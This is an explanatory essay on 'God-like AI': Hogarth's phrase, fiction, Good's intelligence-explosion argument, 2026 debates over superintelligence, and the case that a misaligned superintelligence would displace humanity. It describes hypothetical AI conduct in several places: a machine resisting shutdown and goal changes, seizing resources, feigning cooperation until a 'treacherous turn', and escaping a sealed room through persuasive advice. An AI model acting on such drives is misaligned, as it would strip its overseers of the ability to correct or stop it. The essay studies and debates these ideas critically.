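# God-like AI: machines of near-unlimited knowledge and power, control of the planet, and goals that differ from ours

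## What people mean by God-like AI, and where the idea came from

God-like AI is an imagined machine whose knowledge and power exceed all of humanity's by so much that people could not overrule it. "God-like" describes only how capable the machine would be. It would still run on chips and electricity and be bound by the laws of physics. No such machine exists. The idea is no longer confined to science fiction because several very rich companies are trying to build AI that outdoes people at every kind of mental work, and some of their leaders doubt that anyone could control the result.

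The phrase became popular mainly through Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, who used it in an essay for the *Financial Times* in April 2023. He described a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its environment without supervision and "can transform the world around it". Hogarth used the name for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stated goal of the leading AI companies, because he thought a three-letter abbreviation hid how big a development it would be. But AGI means only an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. One machine that merely matched a human at everything would be about as able to transform the world as one more human, though a million copies of it might be able to do much more. Hogarth was already describing the next stage, superintelligence, which is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in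 virtually all domains of interest.

### Hogarth's warning and the quarrel over his phrase

Hogarth was an insider who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. By his own account, he changed his mind after an AI researcher told him at a dinner in London that AGI was possible "from now onwards".

Hogarth argued that the computing power and money going into AI had grown enormously, while work on alignment, the match between what an AI pursues and what its makers or humanity want it to pursue, had stayed tiny. The computing power used to train AI models had grown by a factor of one hundred million in ten years. DeepMind, then the only AGI start-up, received $23 million in 2012, while in 2023 Hogarth counted at least eight organisations with $20 billion between them. For the 2021 edition of *State of AI*, the annual report he writes with another investor, he found fewer than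 100 people working on alignment across the main laboratories. They made up about 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and 7 per cent of OpenAI's.

To show why that mattered, he borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, the United Nations asks an AI to make the oceans less acidic and specifies that the by-products must be non-toxic and harmless to fish. The AI finds a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

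Hogarth wanted governments to treat research on God-like AI the way they treat experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In a thought experiment he called the Island, experts could work on God-like AI only inside a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and nothing could leave the site to be sold until someone had proved it safe. Two months later the British government put him in charge of the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute.

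The phrase annoyed people on both sides of the argument about AI risk. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, was then attacking an open letter Hogarth had signed that called for a pause in AI development. It dismissed dangerous God-like AI as hype that companies use to attract attention and capital. Gebru advised engineers to build well-defined systems for well-defined jobs: "Don't attempt to build a God." Some readers who shared Hogarth's alarm wished he had chosen other words, since a sensational label gives critics an easy target. Others answered that "God-like" refers to gods as human cultures have pictured them, and that no other short phrase covers the same properties.

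Press coverage gave critics some grounds for complaint. Hogarth had written that God-like AI was not here yet, but Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God* described machines as already advancing "to the degree of divinity". The term "God-like" suits the imbalance of power, because people have usually imagined gods as beings nobody can overrule or stop. It misleads if it suggests perfection, because nothing in Hogarth's description makes the machine infallible or good.

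### Four claims in one phrase

The phrase "God-like AI" combines four claims about a single machine. It has vast knowledge and can learn and predict things that no person or institution can. It is powerful enough to bring about the outcomes it aims at. It is independent of human command, so nobody can retrain it, overrule it or turn it off. Its influence reaches everyone on the planet.

A machine could have some of these properties without the others. An adviser that knows almost everything but sits in a sealed room and can only answer questions would have near-unlimited knowledge and none of the rest. A narrow version already exists. Ke Jie, the Go champion whom DeepMind's program beat in 2017, said it had become "like a god of Go", but its ability was limited to that game. A machine could also have enormous power and obey one person. In Algis Budrys's novel *Michaelmas*, as Nerlich (2024)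 summarises it in *Superintelligence*, a newsman secretly steers world events through Domino, an AI that works for him and can get into any electronic equipment on Earth. Domino's obedience would matter greatly to the newsman, but everyone else would find it hard to tell Domino from a God-like AI.

A system can also have either of the last two properties without being intelligent. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that spread through thousands of computers on the early internet faster than he had intended, and he could not stop it. The program acted independently of its maker, though it contained almost no knowledge. Navigation satellites cover the whole planet and remain under their operators' control.

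"Superintelligence" and "God-like AI" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against AI it considers dangerous, defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. This definition covers only knowledge and skill. People who fear a God-like AI also believe that this much skill would bring power, independence and reach. That belief is reasonable enough to need an answer, because even an isolated AI that can only give advice could, in effect, act through a person who does whatever it recommends. Most of the disagreement about God-like AI is about whether the belief is true.

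### A word for God, and two short stories

Writers applied the word "superintelligence" to God long before anyone applied it to computers. Nerlich traced the word in the *Oxford English Dictionary* to its first recorded use in 1822, in the phrase "Divine Superintelligence". By 1839 it could mean spiritual or paranormal insight, and around 1876 it came to have its modern meaning of exceptional intellectual power. The earliest example she found in English-language news is a 1977 article about *Michaelmas*. The word became common in discussions of AI only after 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how a superintelligent machine might come about and why it might be fatal to humanity. Nerlich thinks the word is now moving back towards its first meaning, because it refers to something people believe in more than something they could recognise.

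Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954) portrayed a machine as a god sixty years before Bostrom. Engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine that holds the knowledge of every galaxy, and one of them asks it whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. When his colleague tries to turn it off, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. The machine has all four properties as soon as it is switched on. Brown doesn't say what it wants, apart from staying on, or what happens to everyone else.

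Isaac Asimov told a gentler story two years later in "The Last Question" (1956). In 2061 two drunken technicians ask Multivac, a giant computer that has worked out how to run the Earth on sunlight, whether anyone can ever reverse the running-down of the universe. Multivac lacks the data to answer. Over the following ages people put the same question to its successors, which spread through space and eventually exist outside it. People become immortal, fill the galaxies, and finally merge their minds one by one with the machine. After the last star has gone out, the machine finds the answer but has nobody left to tell, and says "Let there be light!" Its only goal is to answer the question, and it serves people faithfully for as long as they exist.

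For part of the chain of computers in Asimov's story, each one designs and builds a better successor over a working life of a million years or more.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, made that detail into an argument. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) he imagined a machine able to surpass, in the words that CBS News quotes, "all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". The argument then goes like this:

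1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the people who designed it, and can build a machine better than itself.
4. That successor is a better designer again, and the process repeats. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
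5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The explosion does not quite follow from these steps, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Step 3 gives some improvement in each generation, but step 4 needs the improvements to stay the same size, or at least not shrink too fast. Suppose the first redesign adds an amount *g* to the machine's ability, and each later redesign adds only a fraction *r* of what the one before it added. If *r* is below 1, the total gain can never exceed *g*/(1 − *r*). If each improvement is half the size of the last, even an endless series of redesigns adds only twice as much as the first. We can't tell from the definition of ultraintelligence alone whether real AI research behaves like this or whether better designers find ever larger improvements.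 An explosion also has to be fast, so Asimov's computers would not qualify, because they improve without end but a new model every million years is too slow.

The fifth step holds only if people can learn from the machine how to control it. Good did not say what goals the machine would have, and in 1965 he was hopeful, opening the paper with the claim that human survival depended on building one early. He later changed his mind. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, in an autobiographical note of 1998, suggested replacing the word "survival" with "extinction". The economist Roberts (2026), in *AI*, calls the sentence about the last invention prescient, but if it is, the prescient part is its condition about control.

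### Colossus, the Singularity and Kurzweil's sums

D. F. Jones imagined a machine that stops obeying on its first day. In his novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a sealed computer command of its nuclear missiles because it expects a machine to be calmer than a president. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until it is restored. They then merge and rule the world by threat. Colossus has nearly the same goal its builders gave it, to end war, and it also promises to deal with famine and disease. Most people survive but have no say in anything. Its designer, Charles Forbin, becomes its prisoner and rejects its prediction that he will come to love it.

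*Colossus* is more useful than most fiction of its kind because Jones explains where the power comes from. The computer becomes more intelligent than its makers, but it controls the planet through missiles that people had already connected to it. Even a cleverer machine would have needed another means of control if it didn't have those missiles.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought Good had not followed his own argument to its conclusion. In "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He borrowed the word "singularity" for a point past which existing models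 of the world stop working. This gave him a principled reason not to say what the machine would want, since people living before that point could not know. He considered human extinction as one of the outcomes.

Vinge also argued against relying on a sealed room to contain such a machine. If you were held by captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, he suggested, then within a few years of your own time you could surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that would also set you free. This is a good argument against the idea that an adviser has no power, but it assumes that the captors act on the advice and that thinking fast is enough to foresee what they will do with it. Vinge preferred using computers to raise human intelligence, so that people would be among the superhuman minds.

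The American inventor Ray Kurzweil turned that preference into a forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which gives about 10²⁶ for ten billion people. He projected from the falling price of computing that a thousand dollars would buy as much computing power as all those brains together by the mid-2040s. A world that spent a trillion dollars a year on computers would then buy a billion such machines annually, adding a billion times humanity's brainpower each year. He therefore put the Singularity in 2045.

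The sum equates intelligence with the number of calculations. It leaves out the software needed to make use of them, and a program with a better method can beat a faster one. Kurzweil's machines are also the least alien in this history. In his account, people connect their brains to the machines and the two grow together until we have become the machines, so their goals are ours. In the documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009), he answered "not yet" when asked whether God exists.

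### How people speak of it in late 2026

For most of this history, the people who wrote about such machines did not run companies trying to build them. Now some do, and the descriptions have become grander. In September 2026, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had earlier sketched a dozen possible futures with superintelligent machines, told CBS News to imagine an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, "smarter than all of humanity together, than all 8 billion of us".

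Good's definition required a machine to surpass any one person. Tegmark's sets a much higher bar, humanity as a whole, which is hard to measure because a group's ability is not the sum of its members' abilities. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Humanity's strength lies in division of labour, in laboratories, armies and markets, so the sensible reading of Tegmark's test is whether machines could out-invent and out-plan all of those working together. That reading at least bears on whether people or machines could overrule the other.

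On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X, "Superintelligence is arriving." He argued that AI was still kept from greatly surpassing humanity in every field by gaps in "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", and no longer by gaps in intelligence. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reprints long passages from the post.

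The occasion was an announcement two days earlier by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Common Dreams described the claim as unverified, but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports, citing *Scientific American*, that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. Wang used the proof to make an argument similar to Good's. Its central step, quoted by Raj (2026) in *Superintelligence is arriving*, is that AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so models will be able to automate all of it and become "clearly superhuman at improving themselves".

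This argument repeats Good's second and third steps, with a theorem in place of a definition, and the inference is weaker than Wang made it sound. Mathematicians, and increasingly software, can check a proof line by line without running experiments, but an idea in AI research has to go through training runs that cost money and take weeks. Wang's own list of remaining gaps includes experimentation, and even a brilliant designer would get stuck without the patience for it.

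He then wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improved itself without restraint, or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". That number has become the most repeated part of the post, but it has no unit. Kurzweil's billion was a count of calculations, whereas nobody has a scale on which one mind is a thousand times smarter than another, and Wang did not offer one. The number works as an illustration of a gap so wide that people could no longer follow what the machine was doing, let alone correct it.

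Not everyone accepted the premise. On the same day, Elon Musk declared that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*, while the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, saw no risk of superintelligence coming and thought the danger lay with the people who own the technology. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had told CBS News in September that current systems were nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. She said this before the Riemann proof, but one proof, however hard, is mainly evidence of mathematical ability and only indirect evidence of general capability.

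The line in Wang's post that caused the most argument was "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He also called it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. Two days earlier, Parekh (2026) had explained in *AI* that Silicon Valley was discussing "handoverism", the idea that humanity will or should give AI control of its future, gently and by choice. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted in thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, described it as giving control "to an AI God".

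Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* relays a report by the news site Axios that an old slide from Anthropic, a leading AI company, used similar language. The slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, summed up the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase combines two conflicting ideas, that AI would rule people and that people would control the AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the suggestion that he wants humans to surrender their free will to AI, and said that legitimate democratic processes should govern it.

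Meta's official statement, *The Future is for Everyone*, presents superintelligence as a tool, not an independent agent, that people will use to start businesses and improve their health. The company asks whether a few institutions will hold it or everyone will. A tool for everyone is hard to reconcile with a mind a thousand times beyond its users that, by Wang's own account, they could hardly hope to control. Wang answered some of his critics the next day in a follow-up that appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He insisted that the path was not inevitable, and said that Meta had already delayed its Muse model for months on safety grounds and had called on all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead of on self-improving AI.

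Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, broadly agreed with the original post. But Common Dreams quotes his complaint that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that a government should make it do so. Fithian proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models and that the halt be made international through negotiations with China.

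## The view that a God-like AI would destroy or displace us by default

Many people who want AI companies to stop accept an argument whose main steps have hardly changed since 2008. They think that if someone builds a God-like AI before anyone knows how to choose its goals, humanity will lose control of its future and probably die out, even if the AI doesn't hate people or malfunction. "By default" means that this will happen unless someone takes special steps to prevent it.

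Nick Bostrom made the argument well known, first in a paper of 2012 and then in *Superintelligence*. Its most pessimistic holders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 and mean the title literally. In *The Compendium* (2024), a long online statement of the case, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues come close to Hogarth's phrase: they expect systems so powerful that AI is "best described as a god compared to humans". The argument these writers share has five premises:

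1. People can build a machine far more capable than all of humanity, and some of them are trying to.
2. The machine's goals will match ours only if its makers know how to give it such goals.
3. Its makers do not know how.
4. A machine with other goals has reason to take control away from people.
5. It would succeed.

People who hold this view think we can avoid being destroyed or displaced only by not building the machine, or by learning how to set its goals first. Most of them think learning this will take much longer than building the machine, so they call for delaying its construction.

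The premises support a loss of control more firmly than they support extinction. A machine in control might leave people alive with no say in anything, as Colossus does in Jones's novel. The argument for extinction also requires that people be in the machine's way or that the machine have a use for what they need to live. Bostrom (2012) adds both points in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, saying that human beings might be threats to such a machine and are certainly physical resources.

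The idea that a superhuman machine is possible was respectable long before anyone tried to build one. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, quotes the lecture and asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms can outperform a human brain. That is a good reason to think some machine could outperform us, but not that it could do so by a godlike margin. Leahy and colleagues use a version of Good's argument to support the larger claim. Once AI can do every task a person can do on a computer, it can do AI research too, and they expect it to advance quickly from there to superintelligence and beyond.

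### Why a brilliant machine could have almost any goal

People who first hear this view usually respond that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also be wise enough to treat it well. One reader told Leahy and colleagues that family and friends nearly always respond this way. They picture an AGI as very human-like and want a special reason why it would do anything as extreme as killing everyone.

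Bostrom thinks this reaction comes from having met only human minds. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains would look almost identical. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because it would have evolved. Software has no such history, and Bostrom finds it easy to conceive of an AI whose only final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is to count the grains of sand on a beach or to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

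The general claim, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on another at right angles to it. By "intelligence" he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. If we accept that definition, the thesis follows from how planning works. A search for the best plan needs some measure of what counts as best, but it works equally well with any measure. If you reverse the scoring inside a chess program, the same search will find the weakest moves as efficiently as it found the strongest.

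A philosopher might answer that some truths motivate whoever grasps them, so a superintelligent machine would discover that it is wrong to kill people and would therefore not do it. David Hume denied that beliefs can move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right the objection fails immediately. But Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume. He offers three fallbacks:

- The machine might have a standing desire so strong that it outweighs whatever its moral beliefs motivate.
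- It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs in question.
- Its design might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to our beliefs and desires.

He also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still plan and predict very well, and those are the abilities that would make a machine dangerous.

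Bostrom himself allows small exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system can't hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. A bigger limitation is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. The commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that his defence relies on the claim that someone *could* program a superintelligent machine with overwhelming and stable final goals, which doesn't show that anyone will. Bostrom says a machine's goals might be predictable and humane if its designers knew how to put them in, or if it inherited them as a faithful copy of a human brain. Whether today's language models pick up human values from human writing is a newer and much-disputed question. The orthogonality thesis therefore removes one reason for reassurance, but the argument that a God-like AI would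 destroy or displace us by default also depends on the claim that nobody knows how to choose a machine's goals.

### Why its makers do not know how to choose its goals

Russell traces the danger to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. This works in Go, where winning is all that matters. Outside the laboratory, he thinks people are very unlikely to specify human preferences completely and correctly. Giving a highly competent machine a slightly wrong objective is then enough to cause disaster, even if the machine never becomes conscious or develops a purpose of its own.

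His example of the oceans, which Hogarth borrowed, has this form. The United Nations asks the AI to protect the fish but doesn't mention the air, and the AI's catalyst uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Adding a condition about oxygen would rule out that catalyst. But the next plan might damage something else the drafters hadn't thought to list, and a more capable AI has more plans to choose from.

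There is also a mathematical reason to expect damage on that scale rather than a small, tolerable side effect. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces Russell's statement that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. This happens because even a tiny gain in the objective outweighs any loss in the variables it leaves out. A Future of Life Institute article gives the example of a household robot that has to make a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and cooks the family cat.

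Proponents of the argument accept that a superintelligent machine would understand that the United Nations wanted people to go on breathing, but they think this makes no difference. A machine with a fixed objective would use that knowledge to pursue the objective it already had. The objective itself has to change, and that raises a difficulty Yudkowsky and Soares think is worse than drafting one.

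Engineers make a modern AI system by automatically adjusting an enormous collection of numbers until its outputs score well, not by writing its goals. They can see how it behaves in training but cannot read off what, if anything, it is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies grow these systems rather than craft them, and they compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, including a taste for sweet food, because sugar meant energy. Once humans were clever enough, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but has almost no calories. A biologist watching our ancestors on the savannah would have had trouble predicting that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's preferences to depart from its training in a similarly unpredictable way, so that satisfying them would involve nothing its makers would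 recognise as good.

Evolution is a single example, and it works blindly over generations, whereas engineers can examine a system and retrain it within days. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that repeated correction will solve the problem, because engineers can practise only on machines too weak to take over. The engineers' method then has to work the first time on a machine strong enough to do so, because nobody could correct a failure afterwards.

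Even if a careful company builds a perfectly safe superintelligence, that might not be enough to protect us. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) argues that AI systems consist mostly of ideas, and that ideas spread. Other people will therefore use what the company learned to build less safe systems, because they are incompetent or disagree about what "safe" means.

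### How more power makes a small error worse

A slightly misdirected God-like AI could fail to give us most of what we want, even though most tools become more useful as they become more powerful. Suppose human welfare equals A × B, and there are 10 units of resources to divide between A and B. An even split gives the best possible result, 5 × 5 = 25. A machine that controlled all the resources and was told only to raise A would put all 10 units into A, reducing welfare to 10 × 0 = 0.

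The same wrong instruction does more harm when the machine has more power. A weak machine that can move only one unit from the even split lowers welfare from 5 × 5 = 25 to 6 × 4 = 24, and hardly anyone notices. Welfare falls to 21 if the machine can move two units, 16 if it can move three, and 9 if it can move four. A machine that can move everything lowers welfare to 10 × 0 = 0.

More resources make the loss larger. With 100 units, an even split would give welfare of 2,500, but the machine puts all 100 into A and welfare is again 0. For a budget of N units, the loss is N²/4, so doubling the budget quadruples the loss.

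More power is disastrous when people need some of everything and the machine can push what it ignores low enough. The example has both features, and changing either one changes the result. If A and B could replace each other, so that welfare were A + B, every split of the original budget would give 10, including the machine's. If instead something guaranteed that B never fell below 2 units, the machine would reach 8 × 2 = 16 from the original budget and 98 × 2 = 196 from a budget of 100. That is far below the possible 2,500 but nearly eight times what people had at the start, so in this case a more powerful machine with the wrong goal leaves everyone better off.

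*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, the state of the world has *L* attributes that people care about, and welfare *U* rises with each of them. A physical constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, limits which states *s* are possible, and raising any attribute leaves less room to raise the others. People give a robot an objective that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. The robot raises that objective as far as it can, and nobody ever changes the objective.

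Two conditions then make the outcome as bad as you like:

- For any level of welfare *u*, the states that are both possible and at least as good as *u* form a compact set. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you arrive at something impossible or something worse than *u*.
- At least one attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough before it hits its minimum.

Under these conditions, welfare eventually drops below any level *u*, no matter which attributes the objective mentions or what method the robot uses. The first condition fails when welfare is A + B, because swapping B for A indefinitely would not lower welfare. The second fails when B has a high enough floor.

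Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but they tell the system to raise only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. It ends below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes the objective includes. So early success is no evidence that an objective is safe to pursue further.

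The same paper describes ways to avoid the loss. If the robot leaves every attribute missing from its objective unchanged, and the objective weighs the others as people do, any gain on that objective is also a gain for people. But this requires the robot to avoid side effects on a large set of things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can correct the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. The proof that this works assumes that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. Without the assumption about waste, the best guarantee available comes from switching the robot off immediately, which gains nothing. In theory, combining regular correction with no side effects leads to the best possible state.

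*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works on limiting how hard a machine pursues its objective. A God-like AI would be the machine least likely to keep within such limits. It could change the world much faster than people react, and by definition they could not overrule it, so they could correct it only if it let them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves note that the robot must not hinder people from adjusting its objective.

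### Why almost any goal gives a machine reason to take control

A machine might hinder people who try to turn it off for practical reasons. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, began this line of argument with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2016) summarized it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*: if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, you should try not to be turned off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, though members of his audiences had stood up and shouted at him about it.

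In a conference talk whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that the robot would try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, and would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". This behavior follows from the goal of playing a lot of good chess and the ability to work out how, without anyone having to program it in.

Bostrom generalised the idea and named it instrumental convergence: very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. He discussed five:

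- Survival. An agent that still exists next year can work for its goal next year. It need not value its own life at all, and a program that can copy itself may not mind losing any particular copy.
- Keeping its present goals. A future version with different goals would work for something else. Omohundro imagined a machine that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them. By the standards it has now, the machine should try to prevent that.
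- Greater intelligence and knowledge, which help an agent to choose better plans.
- Better technology, which turns the same materials and energy into more of whatever the agent wants.
- Resources. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost everything.

People can switch the machine off, change its goals, and use land and electricity it could use itself. Whether it wants to play chess or calculate pi, it therefore has reason to take those powers away once it can safely do so. It would act without malice, just as people building a road feel no hostility towards the ants in its path. Leahy and colleagues similarly compare the danger to the way people have driven other species to extinction while reshaping the planet for their own purposes.

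Even a very modest goal may not be a safeguard. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly and acquire equipment for more reliable checks. Each check would be worth less than the one before. But if the AI has no other goals and using more resources has no downside for it, it has no reason to stop.

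By the same reasoning, good behaviour would prove little. A machine weak enough for people to switch off has reason to cooperate with them, because cooperation is the best way to achieve its goal. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* for the moment when this changes. He had already described such a turn in his 2012 paper, where a machine that calculates pi promotes human welfare as long as that gets it more digits. With the same goal, it changes its conduct instantly when it expects more digits from a world without people.

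*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls these tendencies "drives" and defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Designers could therefore counteract these drives if they knew how, and instrumental convergence gives no independent reason to doubt that they will learn. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that nearly everyone in a modern country has reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

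He also listed exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to make its promises believable, or because storing part of them takes too many resources. It might leave resources alone because it lacks the technology to use them efficiently, or because rivals have already taken them. He thought the presence of other superintelligent agents would complicate matters in ways nobody yet understood.

The two men also disagree about how single-minded an AI would become. According to Omohundro, an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money to anyone who notices them. For example, a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would pay to travel in circles. He expects a self-improving machine to find and remove such flaws in itself until it behaves like a perfectly rational economic agent. Bostrom replies that a somewhat inconsistent agent loses little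 if it never meets anyone who can exploit the inconsistency. The argument that an AI would always want more applies most strongly to a machine that always pushes a single goal as far as it can, so predictions from instrumental convergence become less reliable if real systems stay as inconsistent as people.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis might use up the whole Earth to build supercomputers. By late 2026 Alpöge and Claude appeared to have proved it without any such grab for resources, so a hard goal is evidently not enough to cause one. But Minsky was imagining a machine that could take over the planet, and Claude couldn't have done so even if it had tried.

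The remaining claim is that such a machine would win. Yudkowsky often compares the contest to a game against the best chess program. You can't predict its moves, or you would play as well as it does, but you can predict that you will lose. A critic of *The Compendium* objected that chess is perfectly predictable and the world is chaotic, so even an extremely powerful AI would face uncertainty. The same critic pointed out that armies could overthrow most governments but rarely do, and that one small driver controls an enormous dump truck. Another reader answered that a coup is hard because its plotters have to coordinate without anyone stopping them. A dump truck has no plans for its driver to interfere with. Copies of one machine might coordinate much more easily than human plotters, but whether that would be enough to win depends on what the machine could do and what people had connected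 it to.

### What holders of the view ask for

In 2022, Russell proposed that designers make a machine uncertain about what people want instead of giving it a fixed objective. If someone reached for the off switch, the machine would have reason to treat this as information about human preferences. Russell expects such machines to be more deferential. The proposal addresses the conflict between pursuing an objective and accepting correction, but designers would still have to make a trained system uncertain in the right way.

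Others want to stop the building altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. People from such different political camps could all sign because the Statement is so short. It sets no date and doesn't specify who decides when scientists agree. Signatories also don't have to believe all five premises, since someone who thought the danger moderate, or who only wanted the public to have a say, could support both conditions.

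Yudkowsky and Soares ask for much more. They want an international treaty requiring every large collection of AI chips to be kept in a monitored place, and they suggest limiting anyone outside the system to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also prohibit research into more efficient AI methods, and they accept that governments might have to destroy a data centre if a country refused to comply. These measures are extreme but consistent with the belief that a single superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone. Leahy and colleagues also want global institutions strong enough to stop the race, although much of their immediate advice is to tell more people about the danger. One sympathetic reader found this advice an anticlimax and questioned whether tweeting was a good enough reason to quit a good job.

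In September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the British Parliament that would prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. No government has yet enacted a ban. Opponents say that lawmakers would struggle to define where advanced AGI ends and superintelligence begins, that the restrictions could hold back useful science, and that some of the research would continue in secret.

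On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a related post that there was more than a 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. CBS News reported both, along with criticism from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo thought the companies could not control even their present systems. He also objected that even success with superintelligence would concentrate unprecedented power in the hands of very few people.

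### What the stated probabilities can tell us

People who talk about AI risk often give a "p(doom)", their probability of catastrophe. Yudkowsky has put his above 95 per cent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In late 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

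| Who | What happens | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | People lose control, given an unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots | "the next few decades" | "way above 50%" |
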